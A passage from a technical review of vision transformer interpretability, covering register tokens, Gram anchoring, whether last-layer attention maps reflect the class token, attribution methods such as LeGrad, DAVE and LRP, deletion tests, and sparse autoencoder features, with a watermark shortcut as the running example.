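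Fuller and colleagues instead make the image-level token three or six times as wide as a patch token. The model splits this "Jumbo" token into pieces of patch-token width for each attention step, then rejoins them and processes the result with a separate MLP. Compared with 16 registers, Jumbo improves ImageNet accuracy by 13% in a very narrow model and 4% in a somewhat wider one, with smaller gains in large models. It also improves segmentation on ADE20K by 1.9% to 3.1%. Fuller and colleagues designed Jumbo for speed, and these results do not show whether the model's patch tokens describe their own patches more faithfully.

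### Gram anchoring in DINOv3

DINOv3 has four registers, and the norms of its patch tokens stayed stable while its segmentation score declined. Siméoni and colleagues therefore regard this decline as a different problem from artifacts. They mapped how similar one chosen patch was to all the others in the image. At 200,000 training steps the similar patches were close together, but by 600,000 many unrelated patches had also become similar to it.

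Gram anchoring adds a penalty for such changes. Scale each patch vector to length one and write the vectors as the rows of a matrix, *X*_S for the model in training and *X*_G for an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). The product *XX*ᵀ, called the Gram matrix, contains the cosine similarity of every pair of patches. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the two Gram matrices:

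*L* = ‖*X*_S *X*_Sᵀ − *X*_G *X*_Gᵀ‖²

If a sky patch and a horse patch had a similarity of 0.1 in the checkpoint and now have 0.6, the difference of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the penalty. The pair appears twice in the matrix, so it adds 0.5 in total.

Siméoni and colleagues introduced the penalty only after a million steps, and segmentation improved within the next 10,000 steps. It improved further when they gave the checkpoint each image at twice the normal resolution and then shrank the resulting feature map to the usual size, which smooths out irregular patches.

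| Checkpoint | Resolution | ImageNet (%) | ADE20K (mIoU) | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anchoring | – | 88.2 | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| 200,000 steps | Normal | 88.0 | 53.6 | 0.285 |
| 200,000 steps | Double | 88.0 | 55.7 | 0.281 |
| 100,000 steps | Double | 87.9 | 55.7 | 0.284 |

The method gains 5.4 points on ADE20K, far more than registers brought on any benchmark, and loses only 0.2 points on ImageNet. A checkpoint from a million steps worked worse because its similarities had already degraded, and the method can only restore relations that the model once had.

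These results are for the largest DINOv3 model. The smaller ones learn by reproducing its outputs. Siméoni and colleagues saw no degradation of the patch tokens in that process, so they trained the smaller models without Gram anchoring.

Other developers have adopted the technique. *HERO* (2026) describes an encoder for microscope images of tissue in cancer research. After the main training, its developers trained it for 20,000 more steps with a Gram penalty, using the model's state at 200,000 steps as the checkpoint. They gave the checkpoint larger crops with unaltered colours so that its similarities would be cleaner.

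Anchoring can improve one kind of local information without improving another. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* tests how well appearance can be read from tokens and whether tokens for the same point match across different views of a scene. With a checkpoint from the original DINO as the anchor, the Base-size model improved substantially at matching but little at appearance. In the Large model, appearance became easier to read, but matching did not consistently improve. An investigator looking for a small stamp mainly needs tokens that preserve appearance.

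### From a smoother map to the model's output

Registers reliably remove most large norms from patch tokens and make maps smoother. Registers alone give small, inconsistent gains in segmentation, while Gram anchoring and separate weights give clearer ones. These improvements are not evidence that a map explains the image-level output. LOST and the segmentation probe use only patch vectors, so a model could do well on both even if its class token relied on a watermark.

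A cleaner attention map may even make the watermark harder to notice. Suppose a register picks up the watermark in an early layer, and the class token later gives 60% of its attention to the registers and 40% to the patches. The usual attention map leaves out the registers and rescales the patch weights to total 100%, so it doesn't show that most of the attention went to the registers. In a model without registers, an artifact token over the sky might have held the same information. The resulting bright spot would have been in the wrong place, but it could have prompted an investigator to look further.

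Retraining also changes the model being studied. If a hospital wants to know whether its classifier uses a stamp on the scans, examining a new version trained with registers may not answer the question, because the new version may have learned different shortcuts. Test-time registers avoid this problem by leaving the model's weights unchanged.

Lappe and Giese recommend building future general-purpose vision models without registers, because they found that the last-layer attention maps of large DINOv2 models with registers misrepresent how the image-level vector forms.

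## Blocking attention to test whether a clean map is a true one

An attention map over the patches shows a single step of the computation, the last attention layer. Anyone who reads it as an explanation of the output relies on the patch integration assumption, which treats that output as a weighted average of patch features. In a model with registers, the attention step adds two sums:

*o* = Σ *a*ᵢ*v*ᵢ (over patches) + Σ *a*ⱼ*v*ⱼ (over registers)

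If we ignore the class token's attention to itself, the weights in the two sums add up to one, but the usual map shows only the rescaled patch weights.

Suppose an image has four patches, the model has one register, and each value vector has one coordinate for a horse and one for a photographer's stamp:

| Token | Attention weight | Share of the displayed map | Value vector (horse, stamp) | Contribution to the output |
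|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.01 | 5% | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Grass | 0.01 | 5% | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Stamp | 0.01 | 5% | (0, 1) | (0, 0.01) |
| Horse | 0.17 | 85% | (1, 0) | (0.17, 0) |
| Register | 0.80 | Not shown | (0, 1) | (0, 0.80) |

The map looks sharp and centres on the horse, but the output is (0.17, 0.81), which is mostly about the stamp. The patch sum, (0.17, 0.01), has a cosine similarity of only 0.26 with the output. If the register's value vector were (0, 0.05), the register would still take 80% of the attention, but the similarity would be 0.97 and the map would fairly represent the output. An investigator therefore needs to know what the registers contribute as well as how much attention they receive.

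### Reading only patches or only registers

Lappe and Giese first measured how much the class token attends to patches and to registers in the last layer of the four DINOv2 models with registers, which range from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters. They used photographs from the COCO collection and averaged the weights over the attention heads. In the Small and Base models, the class token attends mainly to patches, while in the Large and giant models it attends more to registers. The split varies widely between images in the giant model, and for some images the class token gives almost no attention to patches.

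Parodi and colleagues measured similar shares for the smaller models. Registers receive 17.9% of the class token's last-layer attention in DINOv2-S and 25.6% in DINOv2-B, where one register alone receives 23.5%. The shares are 29.1% in DINOv3-S and 30.6% in DINOv3-B.

To find out what the two kinds of token contribute, Lappe and Giese set the last layer's attention to one kind to zero and compared the remaining output with the full one. They left out the residual connection, which they studied separately. Their main measure was linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let *X* contain the full outputs and *Y* the patch-only outputs, with one row per image and the average row subtracted from each. Then

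CKA(*X*, *Y*) = tr(*XX*ᵀ*YY*ᵀ) / √[tr(*XX*ᵀ*XX*ᵀ) · tr(*YY*ᵀ*YY*ᵀ)],

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The matrix *XX*ᵀ lists how similar each image's output is to every other image's. CKA is the cosine similarity between two such lists, so it measures whether the model arranges the images in the same way with and without the blocked tokens.

For example, suppose there are four images, two of horses followed by two of cows, and each output is a single number. Full outputs of (1, 1, −1, −1) separate the animals. If the patch-only outputs are (3, 3, −3, −3), CKA is 1, because only the scale has changed. If they are (1, −1, 1, −1), perhaps because they separate light backgrounds from dark ones, CKA is 0.

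In the Small and Base models, the patch-only output aligned almost perfectly with the full output. This alignment broke down as the models grew, and in the giant model the register-only output matched the full output more closely. The pattern was the same on ImageNet photographs.

A classification test supported the same conclusion. Lappe and Giese drew one training image and one test image for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, fitted a classifier to the full outputs, and tested it on patch-only and register-only outputs. They counted an answer as correct if the right category was among the classifier's top five. The classifier did poorly on patch-only outputs from the Large and giant models.

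They also show one photograph for which the giant model's attention map is clean but the patch-only output has a cosine similarity of −0.0092 with the full output, so the two vectors are nearly perpendicular. If *p* is the patch sum and *r* the register sum, a right angle between *p* and *p* + *r* means that *p* · *r* = −|*p*|². The registers in this image therefore both outweigh the patches and cancel the patch sum along its own direction. Other images show smaller disagreements.

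### A constant contribution from the registers

These tests respond differently if registers add nearly the same vector for every image, as Fesser and colleagues found for many attention sinks. If that vector is large, it can shift the full output's direction away from that of the patch sum, which would lower the cosine similarity even if the patches supplied all the image-specific information.

It can also make the classification test misleading. Suppose the patch sum is 1 for horses and −1 for cows, and the registers always add 10. The full outputs are then 11 and 9, so a classifier fitted to them puts its boundary at 10. It labels every patch-only output a cow, although the patches separate the animals perfectly. Poor accuracy on patch-only outputs is therefore weak evidence that they lack information about the category. A classifier fitted to the patch-only outputs would test this better.

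CKA is the strongest of the three results because subtracting the average row removes any constant. It is still not fully protected, because even if the registers' value vectors are constant, their contribution varies when their share of attention varies between images, as in the giant model.

Replacing the registers' contents gets around much of this problem. Parodi and colleagues did so after every layer, using zeros, the average register activations over 5,000 images, random noise with the same mean and variance, or the registers of other images. They then trained linear probes for ImageNet classification (accuracy in %) and segmentation (mIoU):

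| Register contents | DINOv2-S, ImageNet | DINOv2-S, segmentation | DINOv3-S, ImageNet | DINOv3-S, segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 67.3 | 71.3 | 62.0 | 78.5 |
| Zeros | 48.4 | 61.7 | 25.4 | 47.6 |
| Average | 67.0 | 71.6 | 62.1 | 78.6 |
| Noise | 67.0 | 71.5 | 62.0 | 78.6 |
| From other images | 67.8 | 71.2 | 62.0 | 78.6 |

Only replacing the registers with zeros substantially hurts performance, and the Base models behave the same way. Replacing the class token with its average value, by contrast, reduces classification to chance. For these tasks, the smaller models need something register-like in the sequence, but it doesn't have to carry information about the particular image.

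This fits the near-perfect patch-only alignment in the Small and Base models, but Parodi and colleagues did not test the Large and giant models, so the question remains open there. Swapping registers between images in DINOv2-g could help answer it. If the image-level vector hardly changed, the registers would be adding mostly the same thing to every image's vector despite their large share of attention, and the patch map would deserve more trust than the blocking experiment suggests.

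*Understanding Multi-View Transformers* (2025) reports a different result from blocking attention in another kind of model, a network that works out the geometry of a scene from two views. Some of its attention heads focus on register-like tokens. Blocking attention to the five most attended tokens in those heads did not change the output of a probe for the scene's geometry, so a model does not always need the contents of a token it attends to heavily.

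### The class token's own residual connection

A model without registers can bypass the last layer's patches too, through the residual connection. The class token after the last attention step is

*o* = Σ *a*ᵢ*v*ᵢ (over patches) + *a*_CLS *v*_CLS + *o*_previous.

The attention map leaves out *o*_previous, the previous layer's class token. Lappe and Giese compared the lengths of the patch sum and *o*_previous in the original DINOv2 models, again using COCO photographs. Both mattered in the Small, Base and Large models, but *o*_previous dominated in the Giant model.

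They also compared the class token at each layer with its final state. In the three smaller models, the similarity jumps at the last layer, which suggests that the patches the class token attends to there strongly affect the result. In the giant model, the similarity rises gradually and the class token is already close to its final state one layer before the end, so the last layer makes only small corrections. Its attention map shows which patches those corrections came from.

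Vector length is a rough measure of influence because a few very large coordinates can dominate it. Lappe and Giese therefore repeated the CKA comparison with either the patch sum or *o*_previous as the only source. In the larger models, the patch-only output again failed to reproduce the arrangement of the full outputs.

They regard the class token as a kind of register, and an experiment by Parodi and colleagues gives this view some support. Setting the class token to zero after every layer lowered DINOv2-S's segmentation score from 70.8 to 33.7 mIoU. In the version with registers, the score fell only from 71.3 to 70.7. Patch tokens seem to get something from the class token that they can also get from registers, although setting the token to zero may exaggerate the effect here as well.

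Lappe and Giese suggest that very large models have enough capacity to finish most of their image-level task before the last layer. The model must then store the result somewhere, in artifact tokens, registers or the class token. On this view, registers clean up the patch map by moving image-level information into tokens that the map doesn't show.

### Building models without registers

Lappe and Giese conclude that a model should have no registers or class token in its hidden layers if its last-layer map is to be trusted. To stop image-level information from returning to the patch tokens, they favour training penalties that act directly on those tokens, such as one that makes each token similar to its neighbours.

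The way attention divides gradients during training supports part of this advice. If the output of an attention step is Σ *a*ᵢ*v*ᵢ and *g* is the gradient of the loss at that output, the gradient reaching value vector *v*ᵢ is *a*ᵢ*g*. *CODI* (2026) points out that when registers take a share Π of the attention, the gradients at the patches' value vectors have lengths that add up to (1 − Π)|*g*|. If registers take 80% of the attention, patches receive a fifth of this training signal. But the calculation covers only one attention step, and patches also receive gradients through the registers that read from them in earlier layers.

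The advice has a drawback, because registers reliably remove artifacts and greatly improve object finding in DINOv2, even if their gains in segmentation are small. It is still unknown whether getting a faithful map also lowers accuracy on image-level tasks, and Lappe and Giese call for a comparison of models of matched complexity to find out.

An alternative is to keep registers but make them easy to trace. Yang, Neskovic and colleagues (2026), in *RATS! Patches Talk Through Registers*, replace ordinary attention with three steps: registers collect information from the patches, exchange it with other registers in the same head, and send the result back to the patches. Patches can communicate only through this register bottleneck, and the average of the final registers serves as the image-level vector. When the model is trained with the ordinary DINO objective, individual registers come to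 represent regions that resemble object parts, such as a bird's head or wings.

RATS's regions matched annotated or automatically generated ones better than those of earlier methods, averaging 39.5 mIoU over five benchmarks against 27.5 for the best competitor. The comparison is uneven because RATS used 192 registers and the competitor 33 region tokens, and the score favours models with more regions by letting several predicted regions match one true region. With 33 registers, RATS still scored 37.3, almost ten points ahead. These scores show that registers can be local, but not that a classifier built on them relies on the regions in the maps.

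Ordinary registers sometimes specialise too. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that some registers in image-generating transformers attended to a bird, its beak or the jungle behind it, while those with the largest norms carried little meaningful content. A register's information can therefore have a traceable source even though the register has no fixed position.

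### Following information back through the layers

The blocking experiment covers only the last layer. Earlier layers have already mixed the patches, and the registers' information about the image originally came from patches. In the opening example, suppose the register took 90% of its content from the stamp one layer earlier and 5% each from the sky and the grass. The stamp's total weight is then 0.01 + 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.73, while the horse's remains 0.17. Tracing back one more layer therefore makes the stamp the main source, although the last-layer map gave it 5%.

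Attention rollout, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues used for their maps, applies this calculation to the whole network. In its common form, it averages each layer's attention over heads to get a matrix *A*, then replaces *A* with ½(*A* + *I*), where the identity matrix *I* represents the residual connection. It multiplies these matrices across all layers to get each patch's total weight. The equal split is a convention, and in DINOv2-g the residual connection contributes far more than half. Rollout also ignores the value vectors, so it treats a null sink like any other token.

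Including the value vectors helps even within the last layer. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TraceCLIP*, multiply each patch's value vector by the class token's attention to it and project the result into CLIP's shared space for images and text. They then check whether the patch that best matches an object's name lies inside the object's box:

| Vector compared with the object's name | CLIP ViT-B/16 (% inside) | CLIP ViT-L/14 (% inside) |
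|---|---|---|
| Final patch token | 19.9 | 14.0 |
| Value vector alone | 21.8 | 26.4 |
| Value vector times attention | 65.7 | 68.9 |

So in CLIP, the patches' last-layer contributions to the class token are fairly local, while the final patch tokens are a poor guide to where an object is. This does not contradict the DINOv2 results, because Liu and colleagues measured the direction of those contributions, not their share of the class token's final vector. A stamp that entered the class token several layers earlier would not appear in them.

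Other methods use gradients to cover more layers. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, average each layer's tokens, compute a score for the chosen category from the average, and measure how sensitive that score is to each attention weight in the layer. They keep the positive sensitivities and average them over heads, tokens and layers. With OpenCLIP, the resulting maps outline objects much better than raw attention or rollout (mIoU):

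| Method | ImageNet objects, ViT-B/16 | OpenImages, ViT-B/16 | OpenImages, ViT-L/14 | OpenImages, ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 43.8 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Rollout | 40.6 | 8.8 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| LeGrad | 58.7 | 48.4 | 47.7 | 46.5 |

Part of the gap may come from the scoring. The test rescales each map to run from 0 to 1 and counts values above 0.5 as the object. A single bright artifact can push every other patch below that cutoff. LeGrad also adds up the layers without chaining them, so it can highlight a patch position where the model stored information from elsewhere.

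Tracing all the way to the pixels avoids that problem. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) does this using the fact that, for a fixed image, each layer acts like a matrix multiplication plus a constant. An ordinary gradient also includes a term for how the matrix would change with the image, and this term can be large and unstable. DAVE drops that term, multiplies the matrices of all the layers together, and averages the result over 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image. Multiplying this average by the pixel values gives the map.

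DAVE's strongest point fell inside the labelled object more often than any competing method's on the four Base-size models tested. In DeiT-III, where Darcet and colleagues had found artifacts, DAVE reached 65.8%, compared with 53.8% for the next best method and 34.6% for LeGrad. In the self-supervised DINO model, DAVE led by only 1.3 percentage points.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards through the whole network, dividing the category's score among the inputs of each layer, ideally without changing the total. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, noticed that earlier versions for transformers assigned no relevance to position embeddings. If a patch's content adds 3 to a coordinate, its position embedding adds 1, and the coordinate has a relevance of 0.8, their rule assigns 0.2 to the position embedding. Their final map adds the content and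 position relevance at each patch. An investigator would have to keep the two separate to distinguish the relevance of a stamp from that of the corner it always occupies.

### Testing the maps by removing patches

A map that highlights the labelled object may still misrepresent what the model uses. Deletion tests check this more directly by covering parts of the image and running the model again. If the map is faithful, covering the highest-ranked patches should quickly lower the category's score, and covering the lowest-ranked ones should make little difference.

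*What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) covers all 196 patches one at a time in each order, then subtracts the average score under the first order from the average under the second. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.27, LRP 0.34 and the paper's own method, BiCAM, 0.38. On a two-class version of the VOC benchmark, rollout fell to 0.15 while LRP reached 0.40. Rollout probably scored low there because its map of an image is the same for every category.

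Position-aware LRP gave mixed results in a similar test by Bakish and colleagues. With DeiT-B, it improved both scores. The average rose from 52.2 to 55.0 when they covered the least relevant pixels first, and fell from 10.8 to 9.9 when they covered the most relevant first. With DeiT-Tiny, the most-relevant-first score got worse, rising from 2.8 to 3.6.

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports excellent deletion scores for rollout on a very small vision transformer. But it compares them with scores for a different explanation method on convolutional networks, so the advantage may come from the model rather than from rollout. Small models can also have poor last-layer maps. *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026) found that the last layer of DeiT-Tiny often assigns too much importance to the background,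 and that rollout over selected layers estimated relevance better than the last layer alone or rollout over all layers.

Deletion tests have the same weakness as zeroing registers, since a photograph with grey or black squares is unlike anything the model was trained on. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared nine ways of filling the deleted areas, using 6,000 explanations of a vision transformer. The ranking of explanation methods depended so much on the filling that the paper concludes deletion is unreliable. Insertion, which starts from a filled image and restores the most important pixels first, was only slightly more stable. Small differences between methods, such as the 0.01 between BiCAM and its closest competitor on ImageNet, therefore mean little unless they hold for several fillings.

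DAVE and position-aware LRP have results for vision transformers up to Base size, and LeGrad has results for much larger OpenCLIP models, but none of the three has results for the Large and giant DINOv2 models with registers in which the last-layer map failed. An investigator could test the methods on DINOv2-g with a planted stamp, because the correct answer would be known. They could train a classifier on the model's image-level vectors so that it relies on the stamp, confirm this by replacing the stamp with matching background, and check whether each method's map highlights the stamp's pixels.

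## Sparse autoencoders on patch, class and register tokens

Methods such as LeGrad and DAVE show which patches or pixels affected an output, but not what the model detected there. If a heatmap highlights a horse's flank, the model could have detected a horse, brown fur or a photographer's watermark. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits each token vector into separate features, so an investigator can map where each feature is active.

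### How an SAE rewrites a token

An SAE is a small network trained on the token vectors of a larger model, which stays frozen. Its encoder turns a token *x* into a long list of activations *z*, one per feature, and nearly all of them are zero. Its decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's direction *w*ₖ and adds up the results:

*x̂* = Σₖ *z*ₖ*w*ₖ + *b*, where *b* is a constant vector.

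Training brings *x̂* as close to *x* as possible while a sparsity rule limits the number of active features.

For example, suppose the token is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). An encoder that takes the dot product of the token with each direction gets activations of 3, 4 and 5. If the rule allows one active feature, the SAE keeps the 5, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). If the third direction stands for a watermark, that single activation is easier to interpret than the two original coordinates.

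The oldest common sparsity rule is the L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the activations. TopK instead keeps the *k* largest activations of each token and sets the others to zero. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch, an average of *k* per token, so a complicated patch can use more features than a plain one.

*ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that SAEs trained with different random seeds produce substantially different dictionaries, and that one concept may be split over several features or missing altogether. Failing to find a watermark feature is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores watermarks.

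### Image-level and patch-level dictionaries

An SAE trained on class tokens or pooled features can detect that an image contains a watermark, and one trained on patch tokens also shows which tokens carry the watermark feature. The patch-token SAE can find smaller things too, because the sparsity rule acts before any averaging. If one patch out of 196 has a value of 8 along the watermark direction and the others have 0, the pooled feature has a value of only 0.04. The 8 may well be among the largest activations in its own patch, but 0.04 is unlikely to be among the largest in the pooled vector.

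*Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024) introduced PatchSAE, which applies this idea to CLIP. It uses an L1 penalty and has 49,152 features, 64 times the 768 dimensions of a token. A feature's activations on individual patches show where it appears in an image. Combining these activations over an image, a category or a dataset shows how often and how strongly the feature occurs, so a researcher can start with features common in one category and then check where they appear.

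Stępień and colleagues trained their SAE with category labels to tie its features to categories. Although the labels described whole images, the features for "Siamese cat" in DINOv3's patch tokens were active on the cat. Image-level labels can thus be enough to find features that are active on the object itself, at least when the object is large.

### Features in every layer

Most SAE studies look only at late layers, where attention has already mixed information between patches many times. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trained TopK SAEs on every layer of CLIP, DINOv2 and a label-supervised vision transformer, and labelled about 6,600 features by hand. In a blind comparison, both the authors and 16 non-experts found the features easier to interpret than single neurons.

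Features in early layers respond to the literal contents of individual patches. One detector for L-shaped corners responds when the corner fits inside a patch but not when the same corner crosses a patch boundary. Features in deeper layers depend on more of the image. One, for example, is active on the foreheads of many kinds of animal.

Some features encode position. In the early layers, they are active on particular rows, columns or single patches, and in deeper layers they cover broader areas. Together they cover the whole patch grid. The paper found that sharp position features in the first layer feed a broader one in the next, which contributes, along with other features, to a feature for the left side of an object.

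To trace such connections, the paper replaces the tokens at each layer with SAE features and estimates how much a feature *u* affects the category's score through a feature *d* in the next layer. The estimate multiplies how much the score changes with *d*, how much *d* changes with *u*, and how far *u* is above its median. Working backwards from the most important features in the last layer gives a small network of features, called a circuit. In the label-supervised model, circuits of features reproduced 94.1% of the category's score on average, compared with 61.4% for circuits of neurons.

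One of these circuits contains a shortcut. Freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti, and the model's "freight car" feature draws on features for graffiti, containers and wheels. In the paper, removing the shortcut feature for each of seven categories with known shortcuts made the model's score better at separating real examples of the category from images that show only the shortcut. The measure of separation, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.8%. Unlike a map alone, this result is direct evidence that the model uses those features.

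However, the circuits don't show where in the image a feature is active, because the paper averages each feature over all tokens. Averaging makes the calculation about 200 times faster, and the paper argues that many tokens encode similar features anyway. As with any pooled feature, an investigator would have to check the patch activations to tell a small graffiti tag from a faint texture over the whole train.

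### Features that belong to one type of token

Fel and colleagues trained a single SAE on all 261 tokens of DINOv2-B with registers: the class token, four registers and 256 patches. Its dictionary has 32,000 features, and each token uses eight of them on average. Each feature's direction must be a weighted average of real token vectors, which makes the dictionary more stable between training runs. The SAE explains more than 88% of the variation in the tokens.

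To find out where each feature occurs, they averaged its activation at each token position over 1.4 million images and called the result the feature's footprint. With *z*ₙₜ for the activation on token *t* of image *n*, and *N* images, the footprint and its entropy are

*ω*ₜ = (1/*N*) Σₙ *z*ₙₜ and *H* = −Σₜ *p*ₜ log₂ *p*ₜ, where *p*ₜ = *ω*ₜ / Σₛ *ω*ₛ.

Entropy measures how widely the footprint spreads. A feature that always occurs on the same token has an entropy of 0 bits. One that occurs equally on the four registers has 2 bits, and one that evenly covers the left half of the patch grid has 7. The maximum for 261 tokens is about 8.03 bits.

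Most of the 32,000 features have high entropy and can occur almost anywhere. Some low-entropy features are tied to parts of the grid, such as the left or the bottom. Three position features, which mark the left, right and bottom of the image, are weakly active throughout the dataset, while typical features are active on few tokens.

Exactly one feature occurs only on the class token, where it is active in every image. Fel and colleagues suggest that it works like an ID for that token. Hundreds of features occur only on registers. The images that activate them most share properties such as lighting, motion blur, artistic style or lens distortion, rather than a particular object.

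The counts of one and hundreds include only exclusive features. The class token can share any number of features with patches and registers, so its lower count does not mean that it contains less information. Fel and colleagues interpreted the register features by looking at the images that activate them, so these features still need a causal test. But the result matters for shortcuts that have no location. If scans from one hospital are slightly blurrier than scans from another, a classifier could use the blur to tell the hospitals apart. A dictionary trained only on patch tokens could miss a blur feature that occurs only on registers.

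Footprint entropy averages over images, so it shows whether a feature keeps to the same place across images but does not measure how much of any one image it covers. A watermark that covers one patch but moves around from photograph to photograph has a footprint spread over all 256 patches, with an entropy of 8 bits. Haze that covers every patch of every image has the same entropy. A stamp that is always in the same corner has an entropy of 0.

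### Shifting the crop by one patch

In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) developed a test of whether a feature stays with the same image content when its surroundings change slightly. They enlarge the image until it is one patch wider and taller than the model's input, then cut out two crops, one from the top left and one from the bottom right. For CLIP ViT-B/16, the crops share a 13 by 13 grid of patches with identical pixels but different positions and slightly different surroundings.

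They compare maps from the two crops using the earth mover's distance, after rescaling each map to add up to one. Turning one map into the other means moving activation between patches. Each move counts as the amount moved times the distance in patch widths, and the earth mover's distance is the smallest possible total. Suppose a feature is active on a single patch in the first crop. In the second, half of its activation is on the same patch and half is on a patch three rows down and four columns across. Half of the activation has moved five patch widths, so the distance is 2.5.

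Ro and colleagues first applied this test to the class token's attention to patches, with separate maps for artifact and ordinary tokens. They used 1,000 ImageNet images and averaged over all attention heads.

| Model | Ordinary tokens | Artifact tokens |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 2.495 | 5.389 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 1.329 | 4.411 |
| CLIP-L/14, larger images | 1.490 | 5.179 |
| DINOv2-B | 0.61 | 6.96 |
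| DeiT-III-B | 0.38 | 5.97 |
| SigLIP 2-B | 3.75 | 7.18 |

In every model, attention to artifact tokens moves much further. Artifacts fixed to certain grid cells, like those in the robot controller, would not explain this, because they would move only one row and one column relative to the image content, a distance of 1.41. If a single artifact landed on a random patch in each crop of CLIP-B/16, the average distance would be about 6.8, not far above the measured 5.389. Shifting the crop by one patch therefore often moves an artifact to a quite different part of the image.

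Part of the gap between ordinary and artifact tokens comes from how many there are of each. An image has only a few artifact tokens, so when one moves, a large share of the map changes. Attention to ordinary tokens is spread over many patches, so small changes partly cancel out. A fairer comparison would use random groups of ordinary tokens, each the same size as the group of artifact tokens.

### The Contextual Dependency Score

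Ro and colleagues then scored every SAE feature in the same way. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on patch tokens, with 32 features for each number in a token and an average of 30 active features. For each feature, they do the following:

1. Choose the five images that activate the feature most.
2. Make the two shifted crops of each image and map the feature's activation over the patches they share.
3. Calculate the earth mover's distance between the two maps.
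4. Divide it by the diagonal of the shared grid, so that models with different grids are comparable, and average over the five images.

The result is the feature's Contextual Dependency Score (CDS). In the example above, the diagonal is 13√2, or about 18.4, so a distance of 2.5 gives a score of 0.136.

Most features have low scores, but the distribution has other peaks at higher values. Ro and colleagues set a threshold between the low scores and these peaks. For CLIP-B/16 it is 0.14, which corresponds to an average movement of about 2.6 patches. Of the 24,576 features in that model, 17,329 fall below the threshold (stable) and 7,247 above it (unstable). The researchers interpret the stable features as local and the unstable ones as global.

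The unstable features are concentrated in artifact tokens. In CLIP-B/16, their activation averages 1.66 on ordinary tokens and 83.45 on artifact tokens, whereas stable features average 31.51 on ordinary tokens and 10.39 on artifact tokens. This fits the linear probe results.

The SAEs reconstruct artifact tokens unusually well. In DINOv2-B, they leave only 0.1% of the variation unexplained over artifact tokens, compared with 3.9% over all tokens, and use about seven active features instead of 29. They may still miss important information in artifact tokens. An SAE can achieve a very small error by reproducing these tokens' few huge, nearly constant coordinates, and the image-specific information may be in the remaining 0.1%.

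A feature can score low even if the pixels under its bright patch didn't activate it. For example, if the model always copies a watermark to the same patch of sky, the watermark feature will be stable there and score low, although its map is wrong. A high score is more useful, as a warning that the feature's location in any one map is largely accidental.

The test can also miss stamps at the edge of the image, where they are common. A stamp in the outermost patch at the bottom right appears in the second crop but not the first, and the comparison leaves that patch out. The SAE may also not learn a feature for a rare stamp. Ro and colleagues trained on four random patches from each image, so if a stamp covers one patch of CLIP-B/16's grid in 130 of a category's 1,300 images, it appears in the training data about three times per pass. An investigator looking for a stamp would do better to train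 on all the patches and add a margin around each image before cropping.

### Removing stable and unstable features

Ro and colleagues tested what the two groups contribute by subtracting the part of each patch token that comes from one group of features, then training linear probes on what remained. The classification probe receives the average of the patch tokens, and the depth probe also receives the unmodified class token.

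| Model | Features removed | ImageNet (%) | ADE20K segmentation (mIoU) | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | None | 74.82 | 25.87 | 0.8841 |
| CLIP-B/16 | Unstable | 75.54 | 26.02 | 0.8616 |
| CLIP-B/16 | Stable | 64.86 | 11.65 | 0.9481 |
| CLIP-L/14 | None | 80.82 | 26.66 | 0.8029 |
| CLIP-L/14 | Unstable | 81.28 | 26.44 | 0.7994 |
| CLIP-L/14 | Stable | 78.30 | 13.89 | 0.8878 |
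| CLIP-L/14, larger images | None | 80.69 | 24.89 | 0.8063 |
| CLIP-L/14, larger images | Unstable | 82.11 | 24.00 | 0.7894 |
| CLIP-L/14, larger images | Stable | 82.89 | 15.48 | 0.8825 |

Removing the stable features cuts segmentation scores by 38% to 55% and worsens depth estimates. Removing the unstable ones makes little difference to segmentation and slightly improves depth estimates. Removing the stable features causes the same large loss in DINOv2, DeiT-III and SigLIP 2.

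This comparison is uneven because ordinary tokens contain very little of the unstable features. Subtracting the unstable features therefore leaves most of the image almost unchanged, whereas subtracting the stable ones removes most of what the SAE found there. Removing random features that account for the same share of the activation as the stable ones would show how much of the loss is specific to the stable group.

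More surprisingly, removing the unstable features raises classification accuracy in all three CLIP models and in every size of the three other model families. Ro and colleagues suggest that a linear classifier can use the remaining vector more easily. One reason may be that artifact tokens are very long vectors, so a few of them can strongly influence an average over patches, and their number varies between images.

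In the CLIP model with larger images, accuracy is highest without the stable features, at 82.89%. The remainder must therefore contain a great deal of information about the category. It includes both the unstable features and everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the result can't be attributed to the unstable features alone. Stable and unstable features are also less cleanly separated in this model, where the stable ones are more active on artifact tokens than on ordinary tokens.

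### Do artifact tokens store texture?

Varma and colleagues instead propose that artifact tokens are "texture sinks", which hold texture and background structure and keep it from interfering with the rest of the image.

One study trained two SAEs on layer-8 tokens of DINOv2-S, one on the register tokens of the version with registers and one on the highest-norm patch tokens of the version without them. For each feature, Gemma 3, a model that takes images and text, described the nine patches with the highest activation. The register features grouped around objects and other high-level categories, while the descriptions of the high-norm features were mostly about backgrounds and textures.

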